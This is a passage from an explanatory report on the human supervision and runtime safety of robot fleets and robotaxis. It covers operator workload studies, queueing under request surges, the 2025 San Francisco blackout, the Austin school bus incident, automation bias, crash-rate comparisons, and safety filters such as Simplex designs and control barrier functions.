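The figure of 174 robots per person counts only the second of these roles. Counting one person in each role would lower it to about 35, and the actual ratio was lower still because field support was a team. Taranta and colleagues write that the roles reflect how much responsibility one person could carry without being overloaded. They expect better hardware to reduce the need for field support, which is reasonable given that the batteries last only 10 to 20 minutes. A company that quotes a ratio of robots to people should still state which people it has left out.

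### The effort of watching

Laboratory studies suggest why a large group of robots is tiring to supervise even when it is easy to command. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024), in *From One to Many*, asked 18 people to keep small wheeled robots inside an arena of about 2 by 1.5 metres. Between one and 15 robots moved at random while the rest stood still. A single button made all the moving robots turn on the spot, so commanding 15 robots took the same effort as commanding one.

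The participants nevertheless rated the task as harder and reported higher arousal when more robots were moving, and they found five minutes of it harder than one. They also became more absorbed with several robots than with one. A group command reduces interaction time, but the supervisor still has to notice when to use it, and the fan-out formula has no separate term for that effort.

The size of the group also changes during a shift, as robots fail, recharge or move to another supervisor. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how these changes affect people, with 34 volunteers in two online studies. Each volunteer watched a series of seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. In every clip one drone vanished, and the volunteer had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7.

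The first study had 16 volunteers and used groups of four to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two from one clip to the next. These small changes had little effect on accuracy but did affect how hard the task felt. Ten drones tended to feel harder after a clip with 12 than after another clip with ten, as if some of the earlier effort remained. After a clip with eight, ten drones felt no harder than usual, and sometimes easier.

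In the second study, 18 volunteers supervised up to 24 drones, and the number of drones changed by larger amounts. After changes of eight or more drones, the differences in perceived workload faded, but accuracy dropped after an increase and improved after a decrease. Some volunteers said sudden increases were stressful or made them feel panicked.

Hunt and colleagues conclude that a large change "shocks" people and resets their sense of workload. They suggest that designers might use this deliberately to clear the effort left over from supervising a bigger group. The results don't support going that far. They had predicted that large jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the ratings showed the opposite. A reset could explain this, but the experiment did not test it separately. Accuracy also fell after large increases, which is a good reason not to try deliberate shocks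 on someone in charge of real robots.

The task was also far simpler than real supervision. Software can easily detect a missing drone, and Hunt and colleagues point out that real supervisors would spend more time assigning work and solving unfamiliar problems. The volunteers could not command the drones, and their answers had no consequences. The safest use of the findings is in planning handovers. A supervisor can probably manage two more robots, but taking on 16 more at once may cause mistakes just when a colleague's group is in trouble.

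### When the requests arrive together

A more serious weakness of the fan-out formula is that it uses averages. A supervisor can handle 21 robots only if their requests arrive evenly, one every 30 seconds, and even then has no spare time. If all 21 robots send requests at the same moment, the last one waits 20 × 30 seconds, or ten minutes.

Even ordinary irregularity causes delays. If requests come at random from a large group and each takes the same time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

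wait = ρ × IT / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up. With 30-second requests, a supervisor who is busy half the time keeps robots waiting 15 seconds on average. At 90% the wait is 135 seconds, and as ρ approaches 100% it grows without limit. A company that staffs its control room right up to the fan-out figure has therefore planned for long queues on a normal day.

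On a bad day, requests for help are not independent of one another. A robotaxi company with 3,000 cars might have 70 supervisors on duty, each needing 20 seconds per request. Together they can handle 210 requests a minute. If each car asks for help every 30 minutes, 100 requests arrive per minute. The supervisors are busy less than half the time, so the company may appear overstaffed.

Then an event affects the whole city, and each car sends a request every 10 minutes. Supervisors receive 300 requests per minute, 90 more than they can clear. If this continues for 20 minutes, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than eight and a half minutes (1,800/210).

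In reality, a car waiting for an answer may not send another request. The queue would then level off, with these numbers at about 830 cars, each waiting about four minutes. The delay is shorter, but more than a quarter of the fleet would be standing still at any moment. If those cars block junctions, they create new problems for the cars behind them, which then ask for help too.

With the same numbers, the fan-out formula gives 91 cars per supervisor when the neglect time is 30 minutes. The company has about 43 cars per supervisor, so its staffing looks generous. If the neglect time falls to 10 minutes, fan-out drops to 31 and the company is well short of staff, even though nothing about the supervisors has changed. Keeping up with 300 requests a minute would take 100 supervisors, and the company would have to find 30 more within minutes.

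### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark on major roads. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in front of the lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them.

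Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of failed traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which they can usually handle alone. According to passages quoted in Smart Cities Dive (2025), a car can also request a "confirmation check" from remote staff before it crosses. Waymo's own part in the problem came from these checks. The trade site IoT Insider quotes Waymo as saying that it introduced them out of caution in its early days and they had worked well in smaller outages.

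This time a large number of cars met dark traffic lights at once. In a statement quoted in part in a news story on LexisNexis, Waymo says that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and that slow responses added to the congestion. It was sensible for each car to ask for help, but the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. The cars were all in the same city, followed the same rule about dark lights and relied on the same group of remote staff.

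Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But at a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials cited Waymo's own data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Frances Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings. The comparison is rough because some cars may have stopped between junctions, and others may have crossed successfully after a long wait.

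Other accounts give the number of stoppages as a number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis that could not move for two minutes or more, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, also writes of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A count of stoppages is more plausible, because Waymo had reported about 1,500 cars across all its cities seven months earlier, and one car could have stopped several times that evening.

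According to SFCTA, someone had to go to the car and move it by hand in at least 63 cases, and police, firefighters or other first responders did this at least twice. These were only about 4% of the stoppages, but each required a person on the street instead of 20 seconds of work at a screen. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and getting in the way of crews responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

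A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders who need one of its cars moved. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times that day, the head of the emergency management department testified, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, with less attention to give a city that was short of power and full of stopped traffic. Having too few supervisors therefore also burdened people who did not work for Waymo.

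The cars' effect on emergency services may have been larger. San Francisco acknowledged in a filing to the state regulator that its records could not show the full effect.

As the blackout went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, suspended the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It then announced a fleet-wide software update that would let cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. In the formula, the update mainly lengthens neglect time. This is sensible, because no company would keep enough staff on duty all year for one evening like this, but it also removes some of the checks that Waymo had introduced for safety, so cars now have to make the right decision without help more often.

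The update deals with dark traffic lights, but the next surge may have a different cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same news story that regulators should demand proof that the fleet could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could simultaneously block roads, damage the mobile network and fill the streets with people. KQED reported that city legislators at the March hearing were not convinced that Waymo's promises were enough.

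This case is more useful than the Wuhan outage for judging supervision because Waymo has explained how the delays arose. But that explanation is the company's own, and the hearing mainly confirmed the consequences of the delays.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

To calculate fan-out for a real robotaxi fleet, an outsider would need to know how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

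The companies said more about what the staff do. Nearly all described remote assistance, in which the person gives advice and the car keeps control of its steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo told the senator that its driving software can reject an assistant's suggestion. Tesla was the exception, because its staff can also take over and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Markey's office doubts that cars reliably reject bad advice, and cites a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

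Waymo disclosed that half of its assistants work outside the United States. It had already said at a Senate hearing that month that it had assistants in the Philippines. The overseas staff need a local driving licence but not an American one. None of the other six companies uses staff abroad. The senator's report does not give any company's headcount or number of cars per assistant. Even that ratio would mean little unless we also knew how often each car sends a request, as the imaginary company with 43 cars per supervisor shows.

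Most companies did give figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. These are the one-way delays in the report, in milliseconds:

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | not reported |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | not reported |
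| Zoox | not reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | withheld | withheld |

Markey's office presents the spread as a safety risk and criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its overseas staff. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters a great deal if it is being steered remotely. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A car that has stopped for permission to cross a junction can usually wait another tenth of a second.

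Several companies said that if their cars cannot reach an assistant in time, the cars enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Many of the cars in San Francisco stopped in the road instead.

The report ends by calling for clear safety benchmarks for remote assistance. A useful benchmark would have to measure how long it takes a person to answer when much of the fleet needs help at once. In San Francisco, the cars stood still for minutes, and the dispatcher waited for most of an hour. A latency benchmark would be the easiest to write, because the companies already measure latency, but it would not cover these waits.

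## Does a human supervisor make a robot group safer?

A supervisor who answers promptly can still give the wrong answer, as a remote assistant did before a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An unoccupied robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the robotaxi set off while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

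The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's assistants with foreign licences work overseas. The stop arms were still out after the assistant answered, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the error.

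The software's ability to reject bad advice did not help here. It works best when the car can detect that the advice is wrong, but a car requests help mainly when its software has low confidence, so it has little to check the answer against.

The assistant was only part of the problem. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars because of a fault in their shared software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025. However, most of the reported violations came after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and a year later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars.

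### What a supervisor needs

To prevent harm, a supervisor needs enough time, accurate information, the competence to judge it, the authority to decide, and a safe action to take. If one of these is missing, the other four often don't help. The pilot in Orlando had the authority to halt the drone show but no quick command he trusted. The OFFSET commanders were the most experienced people available, but one commander's display sometimes lagged half a minute behind the robots.

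In Austin, the car was standing still, so the assistant had time and could safely have told it to wait. Either the assistant's information or judgement was wrong, and the NTSB has not said which.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of ethical questions about drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that supervisors can keep formal responsibility while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree.

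### Four arguments for keeping people

Robots still meet situations that their designers did not plan for. In April 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were sometimes "scared to cross railroads", got stuck at broken traffic lights or drove in endless loops when roadworks blocked the way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic*. A person who has never seen those roadworks can usually find a way round them. But the robot must first recognise that it needs help, and a car that mistakes a flooded road for a wet one won't request it.

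Human supervisors are also too slow to respond to many surprises. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a child. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. These actions were useful but could not have prevented the collision. A supervisor can help with unexpected events if the robot detects its own uncertainty and can wait safely, and if the supervisor can see enough of the scene, knows the local rules and is allowed to choose a different route.

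A second reason to keep human supervisors is that they can weigh values and context that are hard to write into a rule. An opinion piece in Observer imagines a police robot that finds someone lying on the pavement at three in the morning. The person might be drunk, unconscious or the victim of an assault, and each case would call for a different response even though the camera image could be the same.

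The example also supports the opposite view. A supervisor looking at the same image can't tell the difference either, and may have only a few seconds to decide. People who write a policy in advance can consult doctors and police officers, and their policy will treat similar cases alike. To improve on that policy, a supervisor needs time, a way to learn more (such as speaking to the person through the robot), the experience to interpret the reply, and permission to call an ambulance on a weak suspicion. Longo points out that a swarm's software filters, scores and prioritises information before it reaches the supervisor. If the software gives a survivor a low score, the supervisor may never see a case where their judgement would have mattered.

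People might also catch errors that robots with the same software would all make and fail to notice. Nguyen and colleagues describe factory humanoids that share newly learned skills in a nightly update, and list the spread of unsafe knowledge through a fleet as one risk of networking. A person could test the new skills before each update goes out.

However, supervisors also use the same screens, receive the same training and usually see one robot at a time, so a pattern across the fleet can look like a series of unrelated incidents. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, documented 19 violations. To catch a shared error, somebody needs records from the whole group and the skill to find a pattern in them. They also need time before the next update, the authority to hold it back and an older version that is safe to keep using.

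Finally, a supervisor could give the public someone with the authority to stop the system. The Austin dispute shows that a remote assistant has little of that authority. In November 2025, the school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were being picked up and dropped off. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson said that Waymo had "refused to cease operations" during those hours (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The NTSB could not order a halt either, because it has no enforcement power (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

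Waymo argued that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. It noted that the district had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. That total doesn't show which drivers are safer unless we also know how often each kind met a bus. But Waymo has a fair objection to stopping a fleet, since passengers may switch to a more dangerous way of travelling.

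Stopping can itself be dangerous, as the cars stranded in Wuhan's traffic showed. A planned pause during school hours avoids that danger because the cars can stay parked. Whoever orders the pause needs authority over the whole service, enough notice to bring the cars in, reliable incident records and the competence to compare the risks. A senior manager or a regulator has to meet these conditions, and hiring more remote assistants would not meet them.

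### Why people miss what they are watching for

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a contradiction in the design of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they then leave people to do whatever they could not automate and to watch over a machine that is supposed to do the job better than people can.

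Watching for rare mistakes is difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 of a coordinator's decisions per shift and works 200 shifts a year. If the coordinator makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 decisions, the supervisor will encounter about 20 mistakes a year. If better software reduces the rate to one in 100,000, the supervisor will encounter about two a year among 200,000 decisions.

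A supervisor can also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what the robots are doing, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Someone who switches between 40 robots has to work out each situation from the beginning, perhaps from a single camera, and so can't step in as quickly as someone who has followed one robot all morning. When robots work on a joint task, the supervisor must also know the other robots' plans, because stopping one robot in a narrow aisle may trap three more behind it.

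Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily and to stop looking for evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants an automated aid for a simulated flight task. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without it did better at monitoring, while participants with it missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. The study tested individuals in a simulator rather than supervisors of robot groups, but many robot supervisors also rely on software to direct their attention.

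This bias can cancel most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the robots miss one hazard in 1,000 and a person would miss one in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss one hazard in 10,000. But if the person relies on the robots and overlooks nine out of ten of the hazards that the robots miss, both will miss nine in 10,000, only slightly fewer than the ten that the robots would miss alone.

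Supervisors also lose skills they rarely use. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Supervisors of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. If a warehouse's coordinator fails twice a year, staff may be expected to direct hundreds of robots by hand on only those two days, probably at busy times.

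Giving people direct control does not avoid these problems. The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla had notified NHTSA of 17 robotaxi incidents since the service began in mid-2025, including two in which remote employees crashed a car at low speed. Two crashes are not enough to calculate a rate, because Tesla's fleet had only 59 cars when the newspaper published the figure and nobody outside the company knows how far its staff have driven remotely. Remote drivers may also take over in the hardest places, where the software might have crashed too. Still, the crashes show that a person with full control can make the situation worse.

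Bainbridge recommended regular practice, simulators and displays designed for the people who must take over. She did not conclude that people should leave the control room. The work has also changed since then. A remote assistant who answers requests all day is busy, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display applies less to them. However, they see each scene only briefly, and after hundreds of similar questions they may begin to answer from habit.

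### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, extends this criticism to the law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in public decisions, such as software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. An agency can justify faulty software by pointing to the person who is supposed to correct it, and can later blame that person for the software's errors.

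Green would require the agency to show, before adopting the software, that using software for the decision is appropriate and that the proposed form of human oversight works in practice. The public would then be able to review the plan and reject it.

Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet for robots than for courts, which weakens any excuse for not meeting it. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended. A stop arm, however, is either out or folded in, so an operating company can measure how well its supervisors judge such scenes. It could insert recorded scenes with known answers into their normal queue and count the mistakes. Warning supervisors about the problem, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act envisages, is not a substitute for such a test.

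A supervisor who catches only half the mistakes is better than none if the robots would run the same way without one. But Green is concerned that the promise of oversight leads people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected or restricted. For example, a city might allow robotaxis near schools because remote staff are available, and the mistakes the staff miss could then outnumber those the city would have had without the cars.

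### When less supervision could be safer

A supervisor can also make things worse by overriding a correct decision. Let *e* be the share of robot decisions that are dangerously wrong, *c* the share of those that the supervisor corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the supervisor overrides by mistake. If a correction prevents harm *H* and a needless override causes harm *h*, supervision reduces harm only when

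e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × h

Suppose one decision in 10,000 is wrong, and the supervisor corrects 90% of the wrong ones but also overrides one correct decision in 1,000. The supervisor then makes about 11 needless overrides for every mistake corrected. That is worthwhile if an override only makes a warehouse robot pause, but it may not be if an override makes a car brake hard in fast traffic. If the robots were ten times more reliable, there would be about 111 needless overrides per correction, so checking every decision would be harder to justify unless the supervisors improved too.

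The best real-world evidence of how good the robots have become comes from robotaxis, which are fleets of mostly independent cars. The two most important comparisons with human drivers come from Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of the US car insurers. Waymo's own analysis, published on its safety page, covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five US urban areas up to June 2026. The separate IIHS study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

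| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for where the cars drive | Police-reported crashes in the same areas and years |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police |

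Waymo's 82% reduction comes from comparing its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles with 3.77 for human drivers, regardless of who was at fault. People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The serious-injury result implies that Waymo had about three such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58.

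Teoh and colleagues had to read the crash reports one by one and judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They found 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo provided the mileage data. No other robotaxi company does, so there are no comparable results for the others, and Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the vehicles they studied.

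Both comparisons have other weaknesses. Waymo's baseline omits freeways and does not adjust for time of day, and the cities get almost no snow, as Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes. Waymo also has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference may come from modern features such as automatic emergency braking.

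These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to account for such a large difference in injury crashes. The evidence that Waymo's service has fewer injury crashes per mile than ordinary driving is strong, and it is also a good argument against requiring a person in every car to watch the road. IIHS says that drivers who supervise partly automated cars tire of paying attention, and that many trust the technology too much.

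### What the crash rates leave out

Waymo's results come from driverless cars that still have human support. Remote assistants respond to the cars' requests for guidance, field staff recover stranded vehicles, and managers decide where and when the cars may drive. The cars' safety record reflects any crashes the assistants prevent, as well as any that their bad advice leads to. Measuring the assistants' effect would require comparing similar trips with and without their help. Outsiders cannot begin to do this while the companies refuse to disclose how often their staff intervene.

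Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision. Waymo's crash total does not include its car passing the school bus or the 40-minute ambulance delay in the San Francisco blackout. To match the way police record crashes, Waymo's comparison counts only those in which something touched its own car, so it would also exclude a crash between two drivers swerving around a stalled robotaxi. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, argued in Infobae that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams.

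Mileage is also poor evidence about rare failures that affect the whole fleet. Doubling the number of cars doubles the miles, but not the number of years in which a shared server or update could have failed. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. By the calculation used earlier for the shared server, six years without a given kind of fleet-wide failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to one every two years. The real evidence is weaker still, because the fleet was much smaller in the early years and the software has changed many times.

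### Which decisions people should supervise

People can supervise robots by approving or watching each action, such as whether a car may cross a junction. They can instead supervise the goals the robots pursue, the limits they work within and the exceptions they must refer to a person. The evidence on attention and the crash record both count against supervising every action, especially in fast, repetitive work that robots already do well. This evidence gives little reason to stop supervising goals and limits, since people set these for every mile in the crash statistics.

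People's ability to handle unforeseen situations is a reason to have them help with exceptions, provided the robot can wait. Their judgement about values is mainly a reason for them to control goals, such as whether a hospital's medicine deliveries should always go before its laundry. It can also justify referring an unusual case to someone with time to look into it. Shared errors and public authority are reasons for people to control limits, including which updates reach the fleet and when the service must stop.

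Waymo itself set such a limit in May 2026, when it suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that NHTSA's data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. During the suspension, no assistant had to judge each construction site in a few seconds, and managers could study the problem before the cars returned.

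A mistake at this level can affect every robot at once, as it did when the centre of the Orlando drone show was put in the wrong place. But there is usually time to have a second person check the decision and to run tests before it takes effect. The people who set limits also need to know what the robots are doing, so somebody should still review a sample of individual actions afterwards.

Waymo could require its cars to stay where they are while a school bus's stop arm is out, and let no remote assistant override that rule. The software would still have to recognise the stop arm, and a bus with a broken arm might hold up a car until someone came to deal with it. But a wrong "No" from a remote assistant in Michigan would no longer be enough to send the car past the children.

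## How can a robot group be kept safe when no one is watching?

A rule that keeps a self-driving car stopped while a school bus's stop arm is out works even if no remote assistant is paying attention. Engineers can build many such safeguards into robots and coordinators. Each covers certain hazards and depends on assumptions about the robots and their surroundings, so a group without a supervisor needs several safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason.

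### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Nobody can test a complex planner in every situation it will meet, especially if it relies on a language model, but engineers can put a much simpler program between the planner and the motors. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that may have learned its behaviour from data, a monitor, a simpler verified controller, and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. A verified controller is one that engineers have proved keeps the robot safe under stated conditions.

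Suppose a warehouse robot's planner commands a speed of 2 metres per second towards a corner. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the verified controller could still stop the robot in time if it took over after the next step. If so, the planner's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the verified controller takes over, and it may simply brake in a straight line. The planner can therefore issue very bad commands without causing a collision.

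A Simplex design reduces performance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a design gives the planner freedom only in situations from which the verified controller can provably recover. If engineers can prove recovery for only a few situations, the robot will often brake when the planner's command would have been safe. Jäger and colleagues therefore give a mobile robot several verified controllers and switch between them according to the context. Their robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and also when its main controller had only learned to imitate examples.

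A planner that retries after each rejection also raises the chance that an unsafe plan is accepted. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one unsafe plan in 1,000. If a planner submits 100 different unsafe plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^100, or almost 10%. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) notes that standard analyses consider a single proposal at each decision, and derives a guarantee that also covers planners that retry.

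### A rule for keeping two robots apart

A safety filter is a gentler alternative to switching controllers. It changes the planner's command only as much as safety requires. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive while the robots are safe and reaches zero at the limit. For two robots a distance *d* apart, with a minimum distance *D*, a simple choice is

h = d² − D²

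The filter lets *h* fall no faster than a constant γ times *h* itself:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

When the robots are far apart, *h* is large and may fall quickly. Close to the limit, it may hardly fall at all. If the robots drive straight at each other with a closing speed *v*, then dh/dt = −2dv, and the rule becomes a speed limit:

v ≤ γ(d² − D²) / (2d)

With a minimum distance of 1 metre and a constant of 1 per second, the limits are:

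| Distance | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

The closing speed is the sum of the two robots' speeds, so when they are 5 metres apart, each may drive at 1.2 metres per second. If their planners command 1 metre per second each when the robots are 2 metres apart, the filter cuts both speeds to 0.375 metres per second.

The rule also guarantees that *h* never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt), which is always positive. Two robots that start 5 metres apart and approach as fast as the rule permits are still 1.08 metres apart after five seconds, and the distance between them keeps shrinking towards 1 metre without falling below it.

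### What the guarantee assumes

This proof relies on equations that may not describe a real robot accurately. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, the guarantee for such filters holds when the robot knows its full state and the model of its motion is correct.

Sensors always have some error. If they overestimate every distance by half a metre, the robots will come within half a metre of each other while the filter calculates that they are a metre apart. If designers know how large the error can be, they can allow for it by raising the minimum distance to 1.5 metres.

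The formula also assumes that the robots can brake at the rate it uses. On a wet floor, two loaded robots might be able to reduce their closing speed by only 0.5 metres per second each second. Stopping from a closing speed of 2.4 metres per second would then take 5.76 metres. They have only 5 metres, so they would collide even though they began braking within the speed limit.

Delays matter for the same reason. If two robots are closing at 0.75 metres per second and their position data are half a second old, the filter uses a distance of 2 metres when they are actually 1.63 metres apart. It then allows 0.75 metres per second, although the correct limit is about 0.5.

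In the example, both robots slow down, but a forklift driver or a robot from another supplier may not. Designers can allow for this by setting the filter to treat the other vehicle as if it will keep coming. The filter must then react earlier, and a robot with a wall behind it may have no room to back away.

### Safe robots that block each other

If these two robots meet in a narrow aisle, each with its destination behind the other, they slow to a stop about a metre apart. Both planners keep issuing commands to move forward and the filter keeps blocking them, so the robots avoid a collision but never reach their destinations.

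*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) shows that deadlocks of this kind lie exactly on the boundary of the safe states, where *h* is zero. The pull towards each robot's destination balances the push that keeps the robots apart. The paper also gives a decentralised procedure that provably gets the robots out of the deadlock and to their destinations. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) adds an indicator that robots can use to detect when they need such a procedure. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, found that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

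The filter can also fail when robots are crowded together. Every pair of robots needs its own condition, which makes 45 conditions for 10 robots and 1,225 for 50. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) warns that these conditions can conflict, leaving no command that satisfies them all. For example, a robot with others on every side can't back away from one without approaching another. The proposed remedy moves the robots back to a safe distance after a violation, which is useful but weaker than preventing the violation.

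A filter on each robot also doesn't protect the group's larger goals. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing filters protect a vehicle from immediate dangers such as collisions, but do not check whether it can still complete its mission. Some rules should therefore apply to the whole group. In *A Hybrid Systems-Based Hierarchical Control Architecture for Heterogeneous Field Robot Teams*, Ju and Son (2020) put a rule-based controller above the programs that steer a mixed team of drones and ground robots. The controller, which they tested only in simulation, permits or blocks events, such as the start of a task, based on what the team has already done.

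### Limiting how far a mistake can spread

The simplest limits restrict where robots can go and how fast they can move. A warehouse can keep robots out of the area in front of a fire exit, and halving a robot's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter. A boundary must also leave room to stop. At the speed the Orlando drone reached, a drone crosses a 5-metre buffer in about a sixth of a second. These limits can change with a robot's condition. A vehicle with a damaged sensor might continue at walking pace on quiet roads rather than operate normally or stop completely.

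A company should also limit how quickly it updates its robots' software. In a staged update, it installs new software on a few robots and waits before installing it on more. The rarer the fault it wants to catch, the longer it should wait. Suppose a fault in an update causes an average of one dangerous error per 500 hours of operation. Ten robots running for 24 hours have only a 38% chance of revealing the fault, while 50 robots have a 91% chance. A summer trial won't reveal a fault that appears only in snow, even with 50 robots.

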